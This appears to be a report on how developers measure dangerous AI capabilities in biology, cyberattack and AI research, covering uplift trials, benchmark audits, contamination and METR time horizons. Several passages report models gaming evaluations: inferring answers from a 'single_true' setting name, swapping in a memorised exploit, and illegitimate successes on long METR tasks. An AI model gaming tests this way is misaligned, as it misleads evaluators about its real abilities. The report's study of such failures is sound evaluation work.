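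The comparison with the cut-off is much more reliable. With 12 people and a standard deviation of 2, the true average for Mythos Preview would lie between about 3.0 and 5.6, and even with a standard deviation of 3 it would be above 1.8. A trial this small can therefore show that a model is well short of a cut-off, but it is a poor way to track progress between models.

Trials that measure success or failure need far more participants. If 2 of 10 people succeeded without a model and 5 of 10 succeeded with one, the model's true effect could be anything from lowering the success rate by about 10 percentage points to raising it by 70.

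### Expert ratings and tabletop exercises

Anthropic also had more than a dozen specialists work with Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model gives specific, usable information and saves an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a median of 2 would be a meaningful signal for its lower threshold, which covers known weapons. The ratings therefore reached their cut-off, but the protocol trial did not reach its own.

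Ratings like these have no control group, and they depend heavily on the rater. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, two chemistry experts thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0. Several specialists who had tested Mythos Preview thought it was most helpful in the areas users knew least about. One warned that people may simply not notice errors outside their own field.

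A tabletop exercise tests whether a model can make up for missing expertise. In the June 2026 version, Anthropic paired six PhD-level biologists, three of them plant-disease specialists and three general microbiologists, with people skilled at using AI models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic called this the strongest signal from any single evaluation that Mythos 5 might be near its higher biology threshold.

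The September exercise used Mythos 5.1 and had five biologists, two of them specialists. This time the specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

Both results are what one would expect if specialist knowledge no longer mattered much, but they are also compatible with a moderate advantage for specialists. If all six teams were equally good, generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five. No group worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how far apart specialists and generalists would have been without it. Anthropic relied on people's estimates instead. The June graders thought the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and seven of nine participants in September rated the task impossible without the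 model.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

All these exercises ended with a written plan. The nonprofit Active Site tested whether models help people carry out the work. It ran the trial because OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could use a model to do laboratory work otherwise beyond them (METR, 2026).

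*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had almost no laboratory experience and worked without guidance over eight weeks on five tasks that stand in for the stages of producing a virus. The researchers chose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI partly for their high scores on VCT and parts of LAB-Bench, and ran them without safety filters. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

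| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed one. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

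The pooled estimate uses the data better because it combines all five tasks. It suggests a modest benefit and makes an effect larger than about 2.6-fold unlikely. But Hong and colleagues designed this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead on 21. Models seem to have helped people start tasks and get further in them, even when they did not finish.

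The number of words people exchanged with the models did not predict their success at growing cells, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks 2 and 8, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. These opposite shifts are a reason to be cautious about the tabletop participants' estimates of what they could have done alone.

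### The same kind of trial on test questions

Novices gained far more when the task was to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with or without access to models from the same period. Accuracy was about 5% without models and over 17% with them, or about three and a half times as high. The paper's headline figure, 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds.

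Their VCT results allow a direct comparison between people and models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives the range of VCT scores for the latest models in May 2026.

| Who took VCT | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists with the internet | about 22% |
| Novices with models | 27.7% |
| o3 alone | 43.8% |
| Latest models alone, May 2026 | 55% to 61% |

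Novices with models beat the experts, but they would have scored higher by copying o3's answers, which were available to them. The model's own score therefore overstated what these users achieved with it. Models alone also outscored assisted novices on most of the other tests. Humanity's Last Exam was an exception, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, but a few participants had found its questions posted online.

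Models gave no measurable benefit on a long virology task, where people scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, so a model could add less. The uplift measured in a trial depends partly on what the control group starts with.

The written tests also relied on only ten people, who alternated between working with and without models. Each person answered many questions, which makes the result more reliable for those ten but not for novices in general. Some participants in the study had experience testing models or writing prompts, which an ordinary novice would lack.

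### Cyberattack and AI research

Studies of people using AI in hacking competitions address similar questions with weaker comparisons. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) analyses results and work records from a real competition to examine how dividing work between people and AI affects performance. Teams that hand more work to AI may differ in other ways, so a difference in scores would not isolate the model's effect. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows novice learning over time and compares it with the performance of people who attempted a national challenge. It reports signs that AI speeds up a beginner's progress, but a beginner would also improve with practice.

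For AI research, the closest evidence comes from software development. Hong and colleagues cite randomised trials in software development, education and political persuasion, and note that the results often went against what tests of the models had suggested. In a survey on Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked its staff a question closer to its AI-research threshold, but the answers were opinions rather than measured output.

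### Cost and age

Participants in the Active Site trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, for a total of about 22,600 paid hours. The trial ended in August 2025, and by the time the results came out in February 2026, companies had released stronger models. Ho and Berg suggested running laboratory trials periodically, such as every six months, because running one for every release might cost too much. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

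Such a result can quickly become outdated. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the Active Site transcripts, found that the mid-2025 models had often given participants wrong advice, including on which materials and method to use. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, had similarly told Hindustan Times that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong." The reanalysis found that models from 2026 were more accurate.

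### Two readings of the gap

One reading is that tests overstate the danger. Their questions use expert vocabulary and include the details that matter, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a bad answer. A plan also has to work with real equipment, materials and living cells. Anthropic says a large gap would remain between a perfect protocol and its execution. The Active Site trial may even have overstated uplift, since it supplied a fully equipped laboratory and separated the work into simplified tasks.

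Trials could instead understate the danger. An attacker could take longer than eight weeks, work harder, practise using models and get help from other people. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. More than half of the Active Site novices without models grew cells successfully, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

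Both readings can be right about different users. The disagreement matters most for newer models, because the effect of better models depends on what caused the gap. More accurate models should change little if novices failed mainly for lack of hands-on skill, but uplift should grow as models improve if the main cause was bad advice. The reanalysis supports bad advice as part of the cause, but only another trial could show whether people given better advice would finish.

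People's skill at using models may also matter less as models do more of the work alone. The protocols Mythos Preview wrote without human help averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as those written by the biologists who used it. For written planning, at least, a trial with inexperienced users could soon measure the users' limits more than the model's.

Even a clear trial result would not show directly how much risk a model adds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. A developer would still have to decide how much uplift is too much, just as it has to choose a cut-off for a test.

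## Building harder, fresher and cleaner items

Human trials take too long to run on every model, so developers still depend on fixed-item tests and have to repair or replace them as models improve. Developers can remove faulty items, write harder ones or use material that no model has seen in training. Each change alters what a score means, so the old cut-off may no longer apply.

### Auditing the items

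Balepur and colleagues surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control of any kind. Before relying on a test, a developer can audit it in six steps:

1. Show several strong models the answer options without the question, and ask them to guess both the answer and the question. Flag an item if they pick the right answer but guess a question with a different meaning. (Agent tasks skip this step.)
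2. Have two specialists answer each item without seeing the key, then compare their answers with it. Include items that strong models pass as well as items they miss.
3. Run the grader on several correct solutions written in different ways, and on an empty answer, a near miss and a known exploit. It should accept every correct solution and reject everything else.
4. Search the web for each item and its answer, ask models to complete items from memory, and read through the test environment for hints.
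5. Have human experts take the test with the same tools and in the same format as the models.
6. Repeat the audit after any repair.

O'Brien and colleagues used a simpler version of the first check to build their robust subset of WMDP-Bio.

Balepur and colleagues compared automated web searches with human ones, and the best automated version agreed with people on 71% of items. When it flagged an item as being online, it was right 86% of the time, so a flag is good evidence of a leak. But it missed many other items that were online, so a clean result is only weak evidence that an item hasn't leaked.

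Hints in the test environment are easy to overlook too. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to find the protein designs that worked among five candidates. Exactly one worked each time, but OpenAI didn't tell the model that. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that some interim versions inferred this from a setting whose name included "single_true". With that information, a model could get about 20% right by picking one candidate at random, and the cut-off was only 30%.

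OpenAI also had to repair the grader for SEC-bench Pro, which asks models to find flaws in browser software. The public grader could not reliably detect whether a model had triggered the intended flaw, which lowered the highest score a model could reach. OpenAI added an AI agent that checks whether the model's demonstration stops working once the intended flaw is fixed.

Human baselines often come from only a few people. For TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about laboratory procedures, OpenAI tested 12 experts and set the cut-off at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. With 12 people, the cut-off depends mostly on the second- and third-best scores.

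Repairs can create new faults, so the last step of the audit is to repeat it. MMLU-Pro used a language model to write extra wrong options for an older exam to make it harder. Scores fell, but Balepur and colleagues found that some of the new options were implausible and others were in fact correct.

Even a clean test can be too easy. TroubleshootingBench uses questions that experts wrote from their own laboratory procedures, which are not available online, and other experts reviewed the questions. Astra still scored 48.4%, or 63.5% if refusals count as correct, and OpenAI thinks the test may be approaching saturation.

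### Recent software flaws

A model can't have memorised something that became public after its training data ends. OpenAI checked Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench by building a second test set from browser flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the scores on both.

| | ExploitBench | June–August 2026 set |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 41 | 20, all high-severity |
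| Target | The browser's JavaScript engine | The engine and official Chrome releases |
| Scoring | Credit for each step reached in any of five attempts | Rate of complete success |
| Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits |

Astra's score fell by 61 points, but only part of that fall can be due to memorisation, because the two sets also differ in scoring and difficulty.

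The difference in scoring alone could explain much of the gap between Astra's two results. Its 39.0% on the new set must be an average over repeated attempts, because no whole number of flaws out of 20 gives that percentage. If Astra had a 39% chance of success on every flaw on each attempt, it would succeed at least once in five independent attempts on about 92% of them. Under ExploitBench's scoring, it would have been close to the maximum on the new set as well. But if Astra always succeeded on about eight flaws and never on the other 12, extra attempts would add almost nothing, and only the credit for partial progress would raise its score.

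The newer flaws may also be harder. OpenAI warns that some of them may not allow a complete attack, so the highest possible score could be below 100%. Sol, the previous model, fell by 67 points even on the more generous of its two scores. A fall that large in both models could mean the new set is harder or more strictly scored, or that both models had seen the older flaws in training.

There is direct evidence of some memorisation. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to complete the attack. OpenAI gives this as an example and doesn't say how often it happened.

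Memorisation could therefore account for a small part of the 61 points or for most of them. To find out, OpenAI would need to score both sets in the same way and compare flaws of similar severity from just before and after the end of Astra's training data.

The new set is more useful for comparing models. Astra succeeded more than three times as often as Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. The exact score is much less certain. If attempts on the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, a score of 39% on 20 flaws is compatible with a true rate of about 18% to 60% on flaws of this kind.

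OpenAI will also need a fresh set of flaws each time it tests a new model, because the flaws from the summer of 2026 are public and can appear in the training data of later models. Unpublished flaws stay usable a little longer. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, on which Astra solved 10 of 22 challenges and Sol solved one, uses undisclosed flaws in all but one challenge. But OpenAI is reporting those flaws so that the software's maintainers can fix them, and once the fixes are public, the answers may be too.

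### Unpublished tasks scored against people

Dyno Therapeutics' RNA task compares models with 57 people on unpublished data. The task is to predict how sequences will score and to design new ones. People had two to three hours. Anthropic gives each model a graphics processor and a two-hour limit on tool use, and Dyno grades models and people by the same rules.

The prediction score measures how well the model ranks the sequences, so it cannot exceed 1. The design score is the true performance of the best sequence proposed, and it has no fixed maximum. A model that beats every human can still raise its design score, which is not possible on a quiz once every answer is right.

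The task still separates models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model than Mythos Preview, also passed the human 90th percentile on prediction. But its design score fell below the lower cut-off, the 75th percentile, which Mythos Preview had passed.

Human percentiles give the cut-offs a clear meaning, but Dyno tested only 57 people. The 75th percentile of the population they came from could lie between about the 64th and 86th percentiles of this sample. The higher cut-off, the best human score, is even less stable because it would probably rise if Dyno tested more people.

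The human scores also apply only to a short task. In a second version, Anthropic gave models eight graded reports from earlier attempts and a 24-hour budget. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, but no human has taken this version, so there is no human score to use as a cut-off.

Alongside Astra, OpenAI introduced three biology tests that also use unpublished laboratory data. Models predict held-out measurements. Astra's best scores were 0.40 against a cut-off of 0.60 on one test and 0.45 against 0.75 on another. On the third, which measures error, it scored 12.58 and needed 9.40 or lower to reach the cut-off. These results leave plenty of room for improvement, but the cut-offs come from judgement, based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and not from people's scores on the tasks. OpenAI calls the cut-offs preliminary and expects to change them.

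Unpublished results are also scarce. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, a test that uses 21 results from seven academics and asks a model how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. On 21 yes-or-no outcomes, a model that is right 70% of the time could easily score between 50% and 90%.

### Keeping the items that models fail

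Another way to make a test harder is to collect many candidate items and keep only the ones that current models get wrong. This produces low scores immediately, but it also selects for faulty items. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidates have a wrong answer key and that a model answers 95% of the other 980 correctly. It will miss 49 sound items, plus all 20 faulty ones if its answers never match a wrong key. Of the 69 items kept, 29% will be faulty, up from 2% of the candidates.

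The method also makes comparisons between models unfair. OpenAI expected earlier models to do worse than Astra on a fixed set of attacks on its models' safeguards, because attacker programs had written the attacks to defeat those earlier models. On a capability test, a new model could likewise appear to be a large advance just because testers didn't use its mistakes to choose the items. Testers can reduce the problem by using one group of models to choose the items and comparing a different group.

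Some tests, such as LiveBench, regularly collect new questions. This limits memorisation, but the questions also have to get harder as fast as the models improve. Having experts write them may help, as the survey by Akhtar and colleagues suggested.

### Generating variants

Testers can also produce many versions of one item by changing its details. SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can figure out how a program works without its source code, has 262 items made from 19 private programs. The versions differ in programming language, how the program was converted to machine code, and the techniques used to protect it from analysis.

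The programs are private, so memorisation probably doesn't explain high scores. Astra still solved 88.0% of the items in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so the test was almost saturated when OpenAI first reported it. Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four.

Variants of a program add less information than the same number of separate programs would. If the 262 items were independent, Astra's result within four attempts would support a true success rate of at least about 98%. But if a model that solves one version of a program usually solves them all, the test has closer to 19 independent items, and even a perfect score would only support a rate of at least about 85% on new programs.

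Variants are most useful for detecting memorisation. If a model solves the published version of a task but fails when the details change, it probably remembered the answer. The comparison works only if the changes don't affect the task's difficulty, and Ivanov and Volkov's paired questions and added city names show that a new format alone can easily lower scores.

### Adaptive selection

An adaptive test chooses different items for each model. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* describes how the test picks the most informative item for the current estimate of the model's ability, updates the estimate after each answer, and stops when the standard error falls below a preset limit. Because it skips items that are too easy or too hard to be informative, it can finish after far fewer items.

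The most informative test questions change as a model improves. Hofmann and colleagues tracked them in HellaSwag while a model was training, and found that they were very easy at the start and very difficult by the end. A developer may therefore learn little about next year's models from a short test that suits this year's.

Adaptive tests also have drawbacks. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that they give different models different items, which makes results harder to compare and reproduce. The chosen items may not represent the whole test, and some methods need good records of how earlier models answered. *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing* (2025) proposes adding randomness to item selection so that the test uses more of its items and avoids overexposing the best ones.

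A developer could instead give every model the same short, informative set of items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes this option, which makes models easier to compare but gives some of them items that reveal little about them. The paper's procedure first discards any item on which all the models get nearly the same result. This is sensible for ranking today's models, but it also removes the items that every model fails, which a release test will need for the next generation.

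Adaptive selection probably helps most with long agent tasks, because they are expensive to run. But suites of these tasks also have the fewest items to choose from and the fewest past results for estimating difficulty.

### Larger and open-ended sets

A larger test can include a wider range of difficulty. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, so there is room to measure further progress. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, but zero out of seven is compatible with a true success rate as high as 35%. A developer with a cut-off at that level of difficulty would need many more challenges that hard.

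With open-ended tasks, evaluators don't run out of questions, because a model can always make a program faster or a prediction more accurate. On Anthropic's kernel task, Mythos Preview achieved a 399-fold speedup and Mythos 5 a 431-fold speedup, although both were above the highest cut-off.

An open-ended task can still have a ceiling, depending on how testers report the result. In OpenAI's NanoGPT task, a model tries to shorten the time it takes to train a small language model. The score is the share of the original time saved, so 100% would mean training in no time. The best human solution scores 72.4%. A model that halved the human's time would score 86%, and one that halved it again would score 93%. Each halving doubles the speed, but the second adds only half as many points as the first. Reporting the speed-up itself would avoid this.

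Open-ended tasks are harder to grade when there is no simple measure of success. One of OpenAI's retired biology tests scored DNA designs using another AI model's predictions, and OpenAI worried that a strong model might learn to match the predictor's mistakes instead of producing better designs. According to Turner, models taking the newer EUREKA-Bench must invent methods for computational biology, which are scored for accuracy on held-out results and separately for novelty. Unlike accuracy, which can be checked objectively, novelty depends on the grader's judgement.

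### Linking a new test to the old cut-off

A developer that replaces a test has to work out which score on the new one corresponds to the old cut-off. The usual method is to include anchor items, which appear in both tests. If models score much higher on the anchors than on the new items, the difference shows how far the scale has moved.

Suppose the old test has 100 equally hard items and a cut-off of 60%. The developer writes 80 harder items and keeps 20 old ones as anchors. Ten similar models take the new test and, on average, answer 82% of the anchors and 50% of the new items correctly. Under the one-parameter model, the new items are about 1.5 units harder than the anchors. The table shows what models of different abilities would score.

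| Score on old items | Expected score on new items |
|---|---|
| 60% (the cut-off) | 25% |
| 82% | 50% |
| 87% | 60% |
| 95% | 81% |

The old cut-off of 60% is equivalent to 25% on the new items. If the developer kept the cut-off at 60% without checking this, a model would not reach it until it was capable enough to score 87% on the old test. The developer would have greatly relaxed its standard while leaving the wording of its policy unchanged.

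The link's precision depends on the anchors. With ten models and 20 anchors, the equivalent cut-off in this example could range from about 19% to 32%, even ignoring errors in the new items. If the models already answered 98% of the anchors correctly, the range would widen to between about 11% and 47%. A developer should therefore build the link while the old test still measures well.

Leaked anchors cause a different error. If models had memorised some answers and scored 95% on the anchors instead of 82%, the new items would seem harder than they are. The cut-off would then drop to about 7%, and many harmless models would exceed it. Anchors therefore need the same audit as any other item, and keeping them private is safer.

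Developers can also link two tests by giving both to the same models. Anthropic did this with two models when it updated its VCT software. One model's score rose and the other's fell, so there was no sign of a general shift in difficulty, although two models are too few to detect a small one. OpenAI ran both Astra and Sol on the old and new versions of ExploitBench, but the two versions have different scoring rules, so scores on one can't be converted directly to scores on the other. Capability indices use the same idea to link many tests at once.

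### Deciding when to retire a test

Companies have mostly explained each test's retirement separately, after seeing the results. OpenAI retired two cyber tests before Astra's release because models had saturated them, and it is considering retiring two biology tests on which Astra passed the cut-off once refusals counted as correct. It also retired two other biology tests, on which Astra scored well below the cut-off, because it had found faults in them.

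These decisions may all be right, but a developer that makes them after seeing the scores could keep the tests that reassure it and find faults in the others. Rules written beforehand would make that harder.

Such rules should treat each use of a test separately. Once an audit confirms a score above the cut-off, the developer should stop using the test to rule out the ability. The developer can keep using it to track progress until the best scores are within chance error of the ceiling. If there is a serious leak or the grader is broken, the developer should suspend both uses, whether the fault raised or lowered scores.

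A test that no longer works for the strongest models may still be useful for weaker ones. Anthropic ran its old AI-research suite on Sonnet 5 after larger models had passed most of the suite's cut-offs. Sonnet 5 missed the 40-hour mark on the kernel, forecasting and compiler tasks, and comparing it with stronger models helped show that Sonnet 5 did not advance the frontier.

The rules also need to leave time to build a replacement. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents from the security company Armadin beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Few tests of dangerous capability will expire that quickly, but the time needed to build a new one matters even when scores rise more slowly. If a new test takes six months to build and scores rise by 4 points a month, work has to start while the best model is still 24 points below the cut-off.

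Finally, the developer should report scores on both the old and new tests for at least one release, so that it can link them and outsiders can check the result. OpenAI partly did this with its retired biology tests, reporting Astra's scores on them one last time alongside its scores on the new tests.

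## Estimating ability from many tests or from transcripts

Anchor items link two tests, and with enough overlapping results, researchers can link dozens. They can then estimate a model's ability even if it scores near the maximum on many of the tests. They can also learn more from a single test by studying transcripts of how each model reached its answers. Either method is cheaper than writing new items. However, a release threshold requires an estimate of one dangerous ability, and these methods mostly estimate broader abilities.

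### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index puts models and benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which applies the curve from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single items. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The slope is steeper when the benchmark's items are more similar in difficulty.

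A program finds the capability and difficulty values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, but the program can compare two models with no benchmarks in common through other models that share benchmarks with both. Zero on the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65.

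The index still depends on hard benchmarks for nearly all its information about strong models. On WinoGrande, which has a slope of 1, the formula predicts scores of 92.5% for o3 and 93.4% for GPT-5, a gap of less than a point. On a benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 2.6, the gap would be 3.5 points. Combining many tests lets researchers follow progress after any one of them saturates, but it doesn't restore a saturated test's ability to distinguish strong models.

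New benchmarks are the hardest to place on the scale. Ho and colleagues think the index probably overestimates their difficulty, because few models have done well on them yet. The formula also doesn't account for errors in answer keys.

A single capability number leaves out each model's particular strengths. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. This omission matters more for a release decision than the statistical error does. A model trained heavily on laboratory data could improve greatly at virology but not at mathematics, coding or common sense, and its index would barely change.

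A high index is therefore a good reason to test a model for dangerous abilities, but a low or unchanged one doesn't rule them out. Writing style has little effect on the index because most of the benchmarks have fixed answers. Contamination is a bigger concern, because the index would rise if several popular benchmarks leaked into the training data.

### Company versions and slope ratios

Anthropic introduced its own version of the index in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. This version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so Anthropic warns that its index scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

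Most of these benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's ability level. Anthropic recalculated the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, to see how much the choice of tests mattered. The error bars for Mythos Preview were wide because few tests were hard enough to measure its ability precisely.

Anthropic tested whether its progress had accelerated, which would be relevant to its AI-research threshold. It drew one line through the scores of its earlier leading models and another through the recent ones, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 would mean steady progress. The ratio came out between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier releases Anthropic chose as the breakpoint.

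The same jump in scores can produce very different ratios of recent to earlier slope, depending on the breakpoint. Suppose a company's index had been rising by 1 point a month, with releases eight, five and two months before the newest model, and the newest model then scored 6 points above its predecessor. If the recent period starts two months back, the recent slope is 3 points a month and the ratio is 3. If it starts five months back, the gain is 9 points and the ratio is 1.8, and if it starts eight months back, the gain is 12 points and the ratio is 1.5.

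Anthropic uses the slope to rule out a large speedup of its research by AI, reasoning that such a speedup would make ability improve faster than before. That doesn't quite follow, because AI could be making up for a slowdown from some other cause, such as research problems getting harder or computing power growing more slowly. The slope would then look normal even though the company depended heavily on AI.

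In April the slope had risen, so Anthropic had to look for the cause. It interviewed the people responsible for the gains and concluded that the gains came from human research. It gave outside reviewers more detail but did not publish it, so the public can't check this conclusion. The company also noted that the slope reflects work done with older models, and so can't show how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up research. Staff looked into several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution and found that the contributions were smaller than claimed, although Anthropic admits that it followed up only the positive claims.

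thezvi suggests another possible cause, which is that Anthropic had been behind OpenAI on Epoch AI's index and was catching up. By November, the index had the two companies' best models about level. A company that gains computing power and staff, or starts to work harder on the skills that benchmarks measure, can show a steeper slope with no help from AI.

OpenAI included its own version of the index in its November report on GPT-6.2. According to thezvi, the index had too few data points to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra was on the earlier trend or above it. The index showed very little difference between Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, although several other tests separated them clearly. OpenAI concluded that Astra, but not Sol, had reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement. A cut-off on the index would have given the same result only if it fell in the small gap between the two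 models' scores.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon places models and tasks on a scale of human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Models then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

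Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model works by itself.

Using human time as the measure of difficulty solves one problem with item response theory, because a task that no model has solved still has a place on the scale as long as somebody has timed it or estimated its time. But the same proportional increase in human time doesn't always make tasks harder for models by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted more flexible curves to results from 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than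 going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists horizons from the data file behind METR's page, as it stood in October 2026. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Model | Length of task done half the time | Length of task done 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
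| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 minutes (52 to 159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 minutes (24 to 109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5 to 55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6 to 6.7) |

Opus 4.6 has almost twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon at 50% success but a shorter one at 80%. The intervals overlap in both columns, so either ranking could be wrong. A developer setting a cut-off would still have to choose a success rate, and that choice could determine which of the two models reached it.

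#### Why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported in April that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The best models' scores bunch together near the maximum on most tests, but METR's estimates spread out because a model that solves some of the hardest tasks fails too few to show where its ability ends.

The table's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a success rate of 50% on 12-hour tasks and about 37% on 30-hour tasks, which are roughly the longest in the suite. If the model's horizon were twice as long and its curve equally steep, it would succeed on about 47% of the 30-hour tasks. Telling 37% from 47% would take hundreds of attempts at different tasks of that length. METR has 228 tasks, and only five take a person 16 hours or more.

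Small choices in the analysis therefore make a large difference. When METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 using only METR's private tasks, the estimate fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the difference came from a few public RE-Bench tasks, which Anthropic told METR it had not trained on. One METR researcher told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an earlier estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

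A model's estimated time horizon can fall when the model passes more tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person only a few minutes, and those failures made the fitted curve shallower. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper and the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9.

The human times are uncertain too. METR's January expansion of the suite doubled the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. By METR's analysis, about one estimate in five is off by a factor of more than four.

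ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The horizons' doubling time, about four months, changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as two people usually differ, every horizon would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single horizon. This helps forecasters, who mainly need the trend, but a release threshold depends on the horizon itself.

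Anthropic's 2025 checkpoint for AI research is a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The best estimate for Opus 4.6 is well past eight hours, but its interval runs from 5.3 to about 61 hours. To rule out a capability, the developer should use the upper end, which is higher than almost any useful cut-off.

Cheating adds to the uncertainty. According to Metavert, METR's human reviewers check suspicious runs and judged at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. METR also warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The estimate for Mythos Preview was already above 16 hours in May, and the three conflicting estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol followed in June.

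#### Longer and less tidy tasks

One remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one 160-hour attempt would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could take that much time off work.

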